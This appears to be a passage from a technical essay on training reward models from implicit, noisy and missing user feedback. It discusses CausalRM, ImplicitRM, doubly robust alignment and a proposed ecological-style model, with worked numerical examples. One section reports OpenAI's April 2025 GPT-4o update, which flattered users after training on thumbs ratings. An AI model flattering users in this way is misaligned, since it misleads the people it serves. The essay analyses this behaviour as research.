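The factor models above estimate what each rater likes, but not how likely the rater is to respond. Two methods from 2026, CausalRM and ImplicitRM, estimate that probability and use it to train a reward model. Seven people worked on both, including several employees of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The methods learn from ordinary user actions such as clicks, copies and upvotes, so the developer doesn't have to pay raters or interrupt users with questions.

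### Wrong clicks and missing clicks

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalRM* that some feedback of this kind is wrong, and that users are more likely to react to responses they feel strongly about. CausalRM models how the errors arise and adjusts the training loss for them. It then uses inverse propensity weighting, as recommender systems do, to make up for the missing reactions.

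The earlier case of the polite readers, in which 600 of 1,000 approve but the log shows 700 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, illustrates a simple version of error correction. Suppose the developer knows that a quarter of disapproving readers press thumbs up out of politeness and that approving readers never press the wrong button. The loss for each recorded thumbs down can then be

(4/3) × loss for a true thumbs down − (1/3) × loss for a true thumbs up

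The 300 thumbs down count as 400, and 100 come off the 700 thumbs up, which restores the true numbers. In general, if a share e₀ of disapproving readers and a share e₁ of approving readers press the wrong button,

true approval = (recorded approval − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

The log doesn't contain the error rates. A developer who assumed that 10% of disapproving readers are polite, instead of 25%, would estimate 67% approval.

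Using a single error rate for all responses can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of readers like each of two answers, but out of politeness, 5% of the other readers record approval of the first and 45% record approval of the second. The recorded approval rates are then 62% and 78%. Correcting both with the average error rate of 25% gives 49% and 71%, which widens the false gap. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that preference data usually have uneven errors of this kind, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

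Their own method, SelectiveRM, doesn't need error rates. It matches the model's predictions to the recorded labels, with a penalty that grows as the two texts differ more in meaning and as the prediction gets further from the label. It leaves a set fraction of the data unmatched, so labels that contradict those of similar texts drop out of training. This removes careless clicks, but it may also remove sincere minority opinions, because the algorithm can't distinguish between the two.

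Pan and colleagues used a program that flags suspicious labels to estimate how common errors are. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, three datasets also used to test CausalRM and ImplicitRM. It flagged 39% of Anthropic's public preference data, but that figure probably overstates the raters' mistakes. The researchers' count of 321,600 samples is about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset, which suggests that they labelled each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. A rejected response may be good but have lost to a better one, so the program could flag its "bad" label even though the rater made no mistake.

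CausalRM's weights depend on the observation probability, which Wang and colleagues define as the chance that a user gives feedback on a given response. This probability can differ between a recipe and a joke, but it is the same for two readers who disagree about the same joke. The weights can therefore correct for some responses getting more feedback than others, but not for readers with one opinion of a response being more likely to give feedback than readers with another. Recommender methods that estimate the probability from observed features alone have the same limit.

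Wang and colleagues report that chatbots trained with CausalRM's scores improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two sets of prompts that test whether a chatbot avoids harmful answers. A benchmark listing for their paper gives a WildGuardMix score of 0.865. If the two figures belong together and the gain is relative, the comparison model scored about 0.58. In ImplicitRM's tests, chatbots trained with no correction scored 0.77 and 0.81 on WildGuardMix, so the size of the percentage gain depends as much on the starting point as on the method.

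### A copy requires liking and acting

A copy button has no counterpart for disapproval, and satisfied users may leave without pressing it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, which introduces ImplicitRM, describes a copy as a product:

copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the response and 0 otherwise. Action is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it and 0 otherwise. A copy proves that the user likes the response, just as a sighting proves to an ecologist that a species is present. If there is no copy, the user may not like the response, may not be disposed to give feedback, or both.

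| Group | Likes the response | Disposed to act | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no |

"Negative and active" is a slightly odd name for someone who would have copied a good answer but didn't copy this one.

Let p be the estimated chance that a user likes a response, and t the estimated chance that the user acts. ImplicitRM assumes that these are independent once the text of the prompt and response is known, so the chance of a copy is p × t. For a response without a copy, Bayes' rule gives

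P(liked it | no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This is the ecologists' formula for a single blank study, with t in place of the detection probability. If p is 60%, the meaning of a blank depends on how often users act:

| Chance that users act (t) | Chance that a user who didn't copy liked the response |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 13% |

When a user doesn't copy a factual answer that people usually paste into a document, that is strong evidence the user was disappointed, but not copying is almost uninformative in casual conversation, where hardly anyone copies anything.

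ImplicitRM learns p and t together. A language model whose parameters stay fixed converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and two small networks turn this list into p and t. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The networks estimate p and t for a batch of responses.
2. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each of the four groups for every response.
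3. It freezes those probabilities, so that training can't improve the loss by changing them directly.
4. It adjusts both networks to fit them.

With p at 60% and t at 50%, a blank counts as 0.43 of a like and 0.57 of a dislike when training the preference network, and as 0.29 of an active user and 0.71 of a passive one when training the action network. The next round starts from the new estimates. After training, the developer keeps the preference network as the reward model.

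The paper proves that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would have had with everybody's true preferences. The proof assumes that the four group probabilities, which determine how a blank is interpreted, are already correct. But they come from p and t, and p is what the developer is trying to learn, so the theorem doesn't show that training will make them correct.

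### Different preferences that predict the same copies

The log records copies, and the model's predicted copy rate depends only on p × t. Suppose 60% of users like a response and half of all users are disposed to act, so 30% copy it. The table shows ImplicitRM's final estimates for this one response, if each round sets them to the best values for the current group probabilities.

| Starting guess (like / act) | Final estimate (like / act) | Predicted copies |
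|---|---|---|
| 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 30% |
| 50% / 50% | 55% / 55% | 30% |
| 90% / 20% | 92% / 33% | 30% |
| 20% / 90% | 33% / 92% | 30% |

Every row fits the log perfectly, and the starting guess alone decides which answer comes out.

When there are many responses with different texts, p and t must follow patterns in the text. If both networks can represent only simple patterns, this may rule out most of the alternatives, but it can't rule out swapping the two networks. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a model whose "action" network has learned the users' preferences and whose "preference" network has learned their habits predicts exactly the same copies. ImplicitRM's two losses are also symmetric, so the training objective doesn't favour either arrangement.

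An exchange can reverse the ranking of responses, as in this invented case:

| | Like | Act | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True values* | | | |
| Recipe | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Words of comfort | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| *Exchanged values* | | | |
| Recipe | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Words of comfort | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Users prefer comforting words but rarely copy them. In the exchanged model, users are eager to copy them but nearly always find them bad.

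The likelihood alone can't show which function is approval and which is action. Giving the networks different designs or starting values may separate them, but the result then depends on the developer's guess, so new data are safer. Suppose a company randomly enlarges the copy button for half its users, and the share of them who copy one response rises from 15% to 30%. If the button's size doesn't affect what people think of the response, the function that doubled must be action. The experiment doesn't determine the level of either function, because 60% approval with half the users acting and 100% approval with 30% acting both produce a 30% copy rate. Asking a random sample of readers for their opinion would determine the levels too.

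### Tests on simulated users

The ImplicitRM paper uses three datasets in which every response already has a label: helpfulness in HelpSteer, an overall score in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. It converts the labels into likes and dislikes and simulates users who copy some of the liked responses. It then trains reward models on the simulated copying data and compares their predictions with the original labels using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

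| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fit (every blank is a dislike) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Simple inverse weighting halved the R² on HelpSteer compared with no correction, although it slightly lowered the average absolute error. This method assumes that recorded ratings are correct, but the researchers counted blanks as dislikes, so many of the ratings it weighted were wrong. A developer who applies a standard propensity correction to a log of which responses users copied could therefore make the reward model worse.

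The best earlier methods come from work on noisy labels or from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on confirmed positives and cases whose label is unknown. They achieve 83% to 88% of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive fit, so most of the gain comes from no longer treating blanks as dislikes, and a smaller part from what is specific to ImplicitRM. One of these methods, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

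The gain over the naive fit held when five other language models supplied the numbers for each text. Across the five, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.69–0.81.

The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small chatbots, and had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score the safety of their answers. Higher scores are better.

| Chatbot and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
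|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, naive fit | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, best earlier method tested | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B, naive fit | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B, best earlier method tested | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

ImplicitRM came first in all six comparisons. None of them included a chatbot trained with a reward model that had all the original labels, so they don't show how much of the damage the correction repaired. The simulated users were also designed to like harmless answers, whereas a real person who asks a chatbot for malware may well copy the malware.

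### A simulation without uneven habits

ImplicitRM's motivating example is that people copy factual answers but seldom copy conversation. The simulation, as the paper's appendix describes it, doesn't reproduce this difference, because every liked response had the same chance of showing a copy, whatever its subject or style. Simulated users acted on every liked response and on half of the disliked ones, but actions on disliked responses leave no trace in the log, so they don't affect the data. The researchers then randomly hid or revealed copies of liked responses until the share with a copy reached a chosen level.

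When every liked response has the same chance of being copied, a naive model can rank responses correctly and still get a poor R². Suppose half the responses are good and users copy half of the good ones. A naive model that learned the copy rates perfectly would predict 50% for good responses and 0% for bad ones. Its R² would be 0.5, and doubling every prediction would raise it to 1 without changing the ranking. Part of ImplicitRM's advantage probably comes from correcting the scale of predictions in this way. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive model shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked responses that were copied rose from 10% to 90%.

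The safety results suggest that the level isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers trained the chatbots with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. False dislikes also add noise, which may not average out in a limited dataset. But neither set of results tests whether ImplicitRM can separate preferences from habits when habits differ between kinds of response.

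The researchers also tested two variants of ImplicitRM, each with one part switched off. According to the paper's text, the first variant ignored the possibility that a user liked a response without copying it, and the second did not estimate how often users act, but the results table reverses these labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the R² was 0.68 for the first variant and 0.65 for the second, against 0.79 for the full method. Both parts therefore seem to help, but it is unclear which helps more.

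As the text describes the first variant, no blank can be a like, so every blank counts fully as a dislike and the preference loss is identical to the naive one. But the naive fit scored 0.55, well below either variant. The variants must have differed from the naive fit in some other way, perhaps in their training settings, and that difference may also explain some of the full method's lead.

The researchers take the second variant's lower score as evidence that users' readiness to act varies between responses. A simpler explanation could be that the action network, which they froze, had the wrong overall rate. That would hurt the predictions even if the true rate were the same for every liked response.

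The labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so a model that recovers them has learned to predict GPT-4's ratings, which may differ from those users would give.

### The missing user

These methods mainly estimate which responses get feedback, rather than which people give it. ImplicitRM doesn't take the user as an input, so it assigns the same value of t to someone who regularly copies responses and someone who never does, if they read the same text.

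This causes errors when the people who act also have different tastes. Suppose half of an answer's readers are programmers, of whom 90% like it and 50% are disposed to copy. The other half are casual visitors, of whom 30% like it and 10% are disposed to copy. Overall, 60% of readers like the answer, 30% are disposed to copy and 24% copy it. Even a developer who knew the correct action rate of 30% would divide 0.24 by 0.30 and conclude that 80% of readers like the answer. The estimate is wrong because the independence assumption holds within each group but not across all readers.

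ImplicitRM allows dislike to prevent a copy, which makes the data missing not at random, but it assumes that a user's disposition to act has nothing to do with their own opinion of the answer. This assumption fails if someone is more willing to act because an answer is unusually good. ImplicitRM lists a separate limitation, that a copy may be a misclick. CausalRM's error correction addresses this, but ImplicitRM doesn't include that correction.

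Estimating a separate feedback rate for each user would help with the programmers and visitors, but it would require logs that identify users and enough responses per user.

### Protection against a wrong preference model or a wrong sampling record

Other recent methods use the same statistical tools to correct a different imbalance, which arises when the responses in the data come from a different language model than the one in training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer a new model's responses to those of the model that wrote the rated ones, called the reference policy. They combine two inputs. One is a model of which response people prefer, and the other is a record or estimate of how often the reference policy writes each response. The estimate for one comparison is

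prediction + ½ × (w(first) − w(second)) × (actual choice − predicted choice)

The prediction comes from the preference model alone. The actual choice is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and w is the probability that the new model generates a response divided by the probability that the reference policy generates it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a long one and a short one, and people prefer the long one 70% of the time. The reference policy writes the long answer 20% of the time and the new model 80% of the time. People would prefer the new model's response to the reference policy's 62% of the time, counting identical answers as a 50% chance for each. In the wrong preference model below, people are indifferent, and in the wrong record, the reference policy writes the long answer 40% of the time.

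| Preference model | Sampling record | Preference model alone | Weights alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Wrong | Right | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Right | Wrong | 62% | 39% | 62% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% | 39% | 55% |

As in recommender systems, the combination gives the right answer if either input is correct. Xu and colleagues contrast this with training a reward model and then optimising against it, which depends on the reward being right, and with direct preference optimisation, which depends on the reference policy being right. Both of these common methods also assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the doubly robust method doesn't need. Xu and colleagues clip very large weights to keep training stable.

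None of this corrects for raters who don't vote, because the method assumes that somebody judges every pair in the dataset. If 70% of raters prefer the long answer but vote half as often as the others, the long answer wins only 54% of recorded votes. Even a perfect record of which model wrote each answer doesn't reveal the missing votes.

Causal preference optimisation, published by Lin and colleagues in 2024, is an earlier, related method. Xu and colleagues note that it uses a numerical outcome for each text instead of a choice between two. It weights the outcomes to account for how likely the original source and the new model are to produce each text, and a doubly robust version adds predicted outcomes to reduce the variance. This method, too, guards against an unrepresentative sample of texts but not of readers.

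### Thumbs data in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users chose to give. The company considered these ratings often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

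Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery and released the update.

A trial of this kind can randomly assign models to users, but users still choose whether to click. If people who enjoy flattery are more likely to click, the trial's thumbs data will overstate flattery's popularity just as the reward signal does, so the two will agree. The other measurements don't rely on the thumbs buttons, but they have their own selection problems, since users can skip a side-by-side comparison.

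Selection is only one possible explanation, and OpenAI published no click rates that would test it. Suppose 60% of the clicks on a flattering answer are thumbs up. If only 45% of all readers approve of the answer, and those who don't approve click less often, a method that estimates the observation probabilities correctly would lower the answer's score. If 60% of all readers approve of the answer when they read it, the same method would leave the score unchanged, as would a compulsory survey of every user.

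OpenAI's first post about the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), fits the second possibility better. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may sincerely like a flattering answer today but, a month later, regret the decision it encouraged. The developer then needs the later rating, and reweighting today's clicks can't supply it.

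After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery and would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. It also announced an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback, so this feedback will also come from people who chose to give it.

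## Rewriting the ecological model for preference data

ImplicitRM separates whether users like a response from whether they act on it, but treats all users alike. The rater-factor models distinguish between users but ignore missing feedback. The ecologists' model estimates both what each species eats and how readily observers record it, so a version for preference data could separate liking from acting while also distinguishing between users. No published reward model appears to use it. Ecologists have already borrowed methods from recommender systems. In *Predicting Links in Plant-Pollinator Interaction Networks Using Latent Factor Models*, Seo and Hutchinson applied matrix factorisation to several years of pollinator records from mountain meadows, where it compared favourably with several simpler methods. The model below is an untested proposal for adapting the ecologists' model to preference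 data.

### Matching the parts

| Ecological model | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Fruit-eating animal | Rater |
| Plant | Behaviour, such as flattery or refusing |
| Field study | Collection round, such as a month of chatbot logs or a paid project |
| Interaction: the animal would eat the fruit | The rater would approve of the behaviour |
| Focus: the study would have recorded the pair | The round was set up to collect this rating |
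| Occurrence: both species live in the area | The rater saw a response with the behaviour |
| Detection | The rater's willingness to react |
| Body mass, fruit diameter and other traits | The rater's age or country, the response's length or tone |
| Evolutionary tree | Similarity between text embeddings |

The columns are behaviours rather than individual responses because most responses have only one reader. Thousands of people may see a blunt correction, even if no two of them see the same one. Focus works much as it does in a study of one thrush's diet. A project that collects ratings only of refusals has a focus of 1 for refusals and 0 for every other behaviour.

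The last row has no good equivalent for raters. In the Atlantic Forest, information about related species mattered more than any single trait, but raters are not related in this way, and their recorded attributes may be a poor substitute. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the traits could interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The paper notes that traits could not have explained much more, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, the model would probably learn more about a rare behaviour from similar behaviours than about a rater with few ratings from people of the same age and education.

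### Thumbs up only

The ecological rule carries over unchanged to a log that contains only thumbs up. L(i,j) is 1 if rater i likes behaviour j, p(i) measures how readily the rater clicks, and q(j) how readily the behaviour prompts a click:

P(thumbs up) = p(i) × q(j) if the rater likes the behaviour, saw it and had a button to press

P(thumbs up) = 0 otherwise

Showing raters the same behaviour a second time serves the same purpose as the ecologists' second survey. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters like blunt corrections, and each of those 600 clicks thumbs up 20% of the time. The first showing gets 120 thumbs up. At the second showing, 20% of those 120 raters click again, so the estimated number of raters who like blunt corrections is 120 / 0.20 = 600.

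This calculation fails if raters like a behaviour only some of the time. Suppose instead that every rater likes 60% of the blunt corrections they see and clicks on 20% of the ones they like. The first showing again produces 120 thumbs up, but only 12% of those raters click the second time. The calculation then gives a reaction rate of 12%, which implies that all 1,000 raters like every blunt correction. The log would look the same if raters liked 12% of blunt corrections and always clicked on those. Repetition separates liking from reacting only under the ecological model's assumption that a rater who likes a behaviour once will always like it.

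### Thumbs up, thumbs down or silence

A more realistic version replaces L with θ(i,j), the chance that rater i approves of a response with behaviour j. As in the ecological model, it depends on products of latent factors:

logit θ(i,j) = λ₀ + Σ λₕ U(i,h) V(j,h)

Let a be the chance that the rater reacts after approving and b the chance after disapproving. Each response that the rater sees then has three possible outcomes:

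P(thumbs up) = θa

P(thumbs down) = (1 − θ)b

P(silence) = 1 − θa − (1 − θ)b

Responses that the rater never saw contribute nothing. If every rater and behaviour had its own reaction rates, a and b, the model would have three unknowns for every two equations, as in the log with 30 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. The model therefore needs some restriction on these rates.

The simplest restriction is that a group of similar raters has the same a and b for all behaviours. Suppose the group approves of 80% of recipes and 40% of blunt corrections, with a = 5% and b = 20%. Recipes then get thumbs up 4% of the time and thumbs down 4% of the time, and blunt corrections get 2% and 12%. Since approval and disapproval must add up to 1,

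0.04/a + 0.04/b = 1

0.02/a + 0.12/b = 1

The only solution is a = 5% and b = 20%, which also gives the correct approval rates. The missing equation came from using two behaviours with different approval rates, so no survey was needed.

The result depends entirely on the restriction. If people who dislike blunt corrections actually react only 10% of the time, blunt corrections get 6% thumbs down instead of 12%. The equations then give a = b = 8%, with approval of 50% for recipes and 25% for blunt corrections. These estimates are wrong but fit the log perfectly. A third behaviour would add an equation to check the fit, though the check would not reveal every error.

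A looser restriction adds a rater's habit to a behaviour's usual effect:

logit a(i,j) = α(i) + α′(j)

logit b(i,j) = β(i) + β′(j)

These terms could depend on the same latent factors as approval, as they do in the ecological model. This version can represent raters complaining less about flattery than about bluntness, but not a rater who complains about bluntness only when it concerns his own poems.

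*Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* uses a different restriction, in which the chance of observing a rating is a cell-specific factor multiplied by a function of the rating that is the same for the whole table. For thumbs data, k, the ratio b/a, is therefore constant. The approval rates in the log are then already in the right order, and silence is needed only to estimate their level. A reward model used only to rank responses would therefore gain most from the larger model when k varies between behaviours or raters.

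### Pairwise comparisons

For comparisons, the score r(i,x) is a sum of products of the rater's factors and the response's, and a network calculates the response's factors from its text. If c = σ(r(i,x) − r(i,y)) is the chance that the rater prefers x, and v(x) is the chance of voting after preferring x, then

P(vote for x) = c × v(x)

P(vote for y) = (1 − c) × v(y)

P(no vote) = 1 − c × v(x) − (1 − c) × v(y)

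Dividing the first line by the sum of the first two gives the share of recorded votes that x wins:

P(x wins, given a vote) = σ(r(i,x) − r(i,y) + log v(x) − log v(y))

Willingness to vote therefore acts as a bonus added to the score. For the earlier user who voted four times as often when she preferred the shorter answer, short answers get a bonus of log 4, or 1.39. An ordinary reward model learns the sum of the score and the bonus. To separate them, the developer needs a count of the comparisons the user saw but skipped, and a restriction on v like those on a and b.

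People may also vote only when they feel strongly. Suppose x's true score is 1 point higher than y's, and the difference a rater feels varies around that value as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the rater votes only when the felt difference is larger than 1 in either direction, x wins 81% of the recorded votes instead of 73%. Researchers sometimes impose a similar filter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences on a five-point scale, found that people often changed their minds about "slightly better" judgements, and tested its models only on the "much better" ones.

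### What exposure logs can add

Ecologists usually have to guess which species were present, and the predicted prevalence in Africa was either 27.7% or about 5% depending on that guess. Kampe and colleagues note that their model accepts known occurrence as data in the rare cases where somebody has collected it. A chatbot company can collect such data for every conversation by logging each response its servers send.

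Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users receive a blunt correction and 60 of them like it, while 800 receive a flattering answer and 400 like it. A quarter of the people who like a response press thumbs up, so the log contains 15 thumbs up for the blunt correction and 100 for the flattering answer. The table shows the approval rates the developer would estimate under different assumptions about exposure if the reaction rate is known.

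| Assumption about exposure | Blunt correction | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| The server log is right (100 and 800 users) | 60% | 50% |
| All 1,000 users saw both | 6% | 40% |
| Only users who clicked saw them | 100% | 100% |

Under the second assumption, flattery ranks first by a wide margin, but only because the chatbot seldom wrote blunt corrections. Under the third, the elephant problem recurs because the data contain no case in which somebody saw a response and didn't like it. A researcher who has only rated responses must make some assumption of this kind.

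Server logs show which answers were delivered but not whether users read them. If users read only half the flattering answers they receive, the thumbs-up-only estimate for flattery falls from 50% to 25%. The three-outcome model is less sensitive to unread answers because they reduce thumbs up and thumbs down by the same proportion. If users read the same share of every kind of answer, the estimated reaction rates fall but the approval rates stay correct. However, users probably leave long answers unread more often than short ones, so the developer would need to adjust for the difference or measure how far users scroll.

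### Where preferences differ from diets

The ecological model assigns each pair of species a single value for the whole forest, but a person's reaction to a behaviour can depend on context. For example, someone may enjoy flattery about a wedding speech and resent it in a code review. The developer could use a separate column for each behaviour in each context, but 50 behaviours in 20 contexts would make 1,000 columns, with far fewer ratings in each.

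The form of the question can also affect which option a rater appears to prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating on a numerical scale. The same rater may therefore appear to have different preferences in a round of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than in a round of comparisons. A separate adjustment for each round could correct for a general tendency to rate generously, but not for a change in the order of the rater's preferences.

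People sometimes answer the same question differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their first choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If every comparison were equally uncertain and nobody called a tie, this would mean that people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. The sample is small, so the margin of error is wide, but the result fits much better with a model in which θ is a probability than with one in which L is fixed.

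Mistaken records are a more serious problem for preference data than for the bird studies. Papadogeorgou and colleagues assume that one record proves an interaction. If a rater who dislikes flattery sees it 100 times and presses thumbs up by accident 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false record is 63%. A single false record would make the thumbs-up-only model assign probability 1 to the rater liking flattery.

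Ecologists have models that drop this assumption. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) estimates how often each annotator of birdsong recordings correctly reports a species that is there and how often they report one that isn't. Annotators with more expertise generally had higher estimated rates of correct detection, which is some evidence that the estimates are sensible. A preference model could include similar error rates for clicks. With e₀ for the share of disapproving reactions that come out as thumbs up, and e₁ for the reverse,

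P(thumbs up) = θa(1 − e₁) + (1 − θ)b e₀

This adds two more unknowns to a model that already depends on restrictions, so the developer would need outside evidence about the errors.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes one source of such evidence. Its method shows users two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, while careless users should choose each about equally. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and filters the data accordingly. It models the quality of a label but not whether the user gives one. It could also classify users as careless when they prefer the weaker model's style.

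Preference datasets also contain little repetition. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five annotators per sample, then kept the three judgements that agreed most, so a dissenting judgement could be dropped because of its value. Grouping responses into behaviours increases the overlap between raters, but least for rare behaviours, where the overlap is needed. If 1,000 raters each judge 100 responses, a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of responses gets about 100 ratings in total, and few raters will see it twice.

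The ecologists' sampler would also be too slow. It took 86 minutes per thousand rounds for about 119,000 pairs of species. At the same speed per pair, a million users and 50 behaviours would take 25 days per thousand rounds, or five and a half years for 80,000 rounds. A developer could instead train a network to minimise the sum of −log P(outcome) over all the responses that users saw. This is possible because the three-outcome formulas already add up the probabilities of the different ways silence can arise.

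Ordinary training is faster than sampling, but it returns only one set of values when many combinations of tastes and habits fit the data, where a good sampler would return a wide range. The developer could train from several starting points and compare the results. Large differences would be a reason to doubt the answer, but agreement wouldn't prove it right.

### Datasets with complete tables

To test whether the model recovers missing ratings, researchers need a complete set of ratings, so that they can hide some and compare the model's predictions with them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides one. In the part called DICES-350, 123 US raters each judged the safety of a chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers discarded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which leaves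 a complete table of 36,400 ratings from 104 raters. In the larger part, DICES-990, each rater saw only some of the conversations.

| Dataset | Complete table | What people rated | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 raters × 350 conversations | Safety of a reply: safe, unsafe or unsure | No preferences between replies |
| PluriHarms | 100 raters × 150 prompts | Harmfulness from 0 to 100 | Prompts, not responses |
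| KuaiRec | 1,411 users × 3,327 videos, 99.6% full | Nothing: the data record how much of each video users watched | Watching is not approval |

Researchers can use DICES-350 to test whether a model can recover hidden judgements, but not to test a reward model fully. Each conversation has only one reply to judge, so the data contain no comparisons, and a reply rated safe may still be useless. The conversations also came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot. But the raters' age group, gender and ethnicity are known, and experts labelled each conversation's topic and degree of harm, so researchers can examine small groups and rare subjects separately.

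The published data include the 19 discarded raters, so a test could run with and without them. The purpose is to recover what the raters said, so the experts' safety labels would be the wrong standard. The experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations, mostly by judging unsafe a reply that the majority considered safe.

*KuaiRec* (2022) introduced the video data, which come from the Chinese platform Kuaishou. They would be used to test whether the method works at a larger scale. Besides a nearly complete table, the data include a sparse one that covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos and is 16.3% full. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) trains recommenders on the sparse table and checks them against the nearly complete one. The gaps in the sparse table come from a real platform, not from researchers hiding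 ratings.

### A test with known gaps

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) used known rules to remove entries from tables of language models' answers to test questions. It removed them completely at random, at random and not at random, and compared several methods on the remaining entries. A test on DICES-350 could similarly hide entries using the following rules.

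| Ratings that stay in the log | What the rule would test |
|---|---|
| 10% of all ratings, chosen at random | Whether a correction does harm when none is needed |
| 20% on some topics, 5% on others | Correction for observed differences |
| 20% of "unsafe" ratings, 5% of "safe" ones | Correction when the rating affects recording |
| As above, but with a different ratio for each topic | Whether the order of topics survives |
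| As above, but with a different ratio for each pairing of rater and topic | What happens when the joint model's own assumption is wrong |

About 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 are "safe" and 33% are "unsafe". Under the third rule, the log would contain about 1,100 safe ratings and 2,400 unsafe ones, so "unsafe" would make up 69% of the two combined instead of the true 35%. The fifth rule matters most, because Papadogeorgou and colleagues only simulated forests in which detection followed the model's own rule.

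Researchers could then fit four models to each log: a naive one that ignores the missing ratings, one with inverse propensity weights, one with rater factors, and the joint model with three outcomes. All four should get the same information, unlike in the Yahoo comparison, where the weighted method used a random sample of ratings that the joint model apparently didn't have. A fifth model trained on the complete ratings would show the best achievable result, and a constant guess would show how much of any improvement comes from getting the average right.

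The main score should be how well each model orders the hidden ratings, with separate results for rare topics and for groups of raters who seldom respond. About 7% of the conversations, or 25, concern medical topics, and under the third rule they would have roughly 250 recorded ratings. Repeating the hiding hundreds of times could average out chance differences in which ratings are kept, but there would still be only 25 medical conversations and, for example, 13 multiracial raters, so a clear result for such small groups would need more data.

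Exposure needs a separate version of the test. The researchers could pretend that each rater saw only 30% of the conversations, then run the joint model twice, once with the true exposure log and once assuming that every rater saw every conversation. The difference between the two runs would measure how much the log improves accuracy.

Testing a chatbot trained on each reward would require new data. A company could write a tactful, a flattering and a blunt response to each of 100 prompts and have 200 people rate all 300 responses. At 50 cents a rating, the 60,000 ratings would cost $30,000. The raters would first read the responses in an ordinary chat window with optional thumbs buttons, then return a few days later for compulsory ratings. Ratings would be missing from the first session because people chose not to click, rather than because a rule removed them, and the compulsory ratings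 would show what those people thought. The first session could omit the buttons for a random subset of responses, to check whether clicking influenced the later ratings.

The company would then train chatbots that differ only in their reward model, including one whose reward model was trained on all the compulsory ratings. A new random sample of people, who must answer every question, would rate the chatbots' responses to new prompts. If they approved of 50% of responses from the chatbot trained with the naive reward model, 59% from the one trained with the joint model and 62% from the one trained with complete ratings, the joint model would have recovered three quarters of the approval lost to missing ratings.

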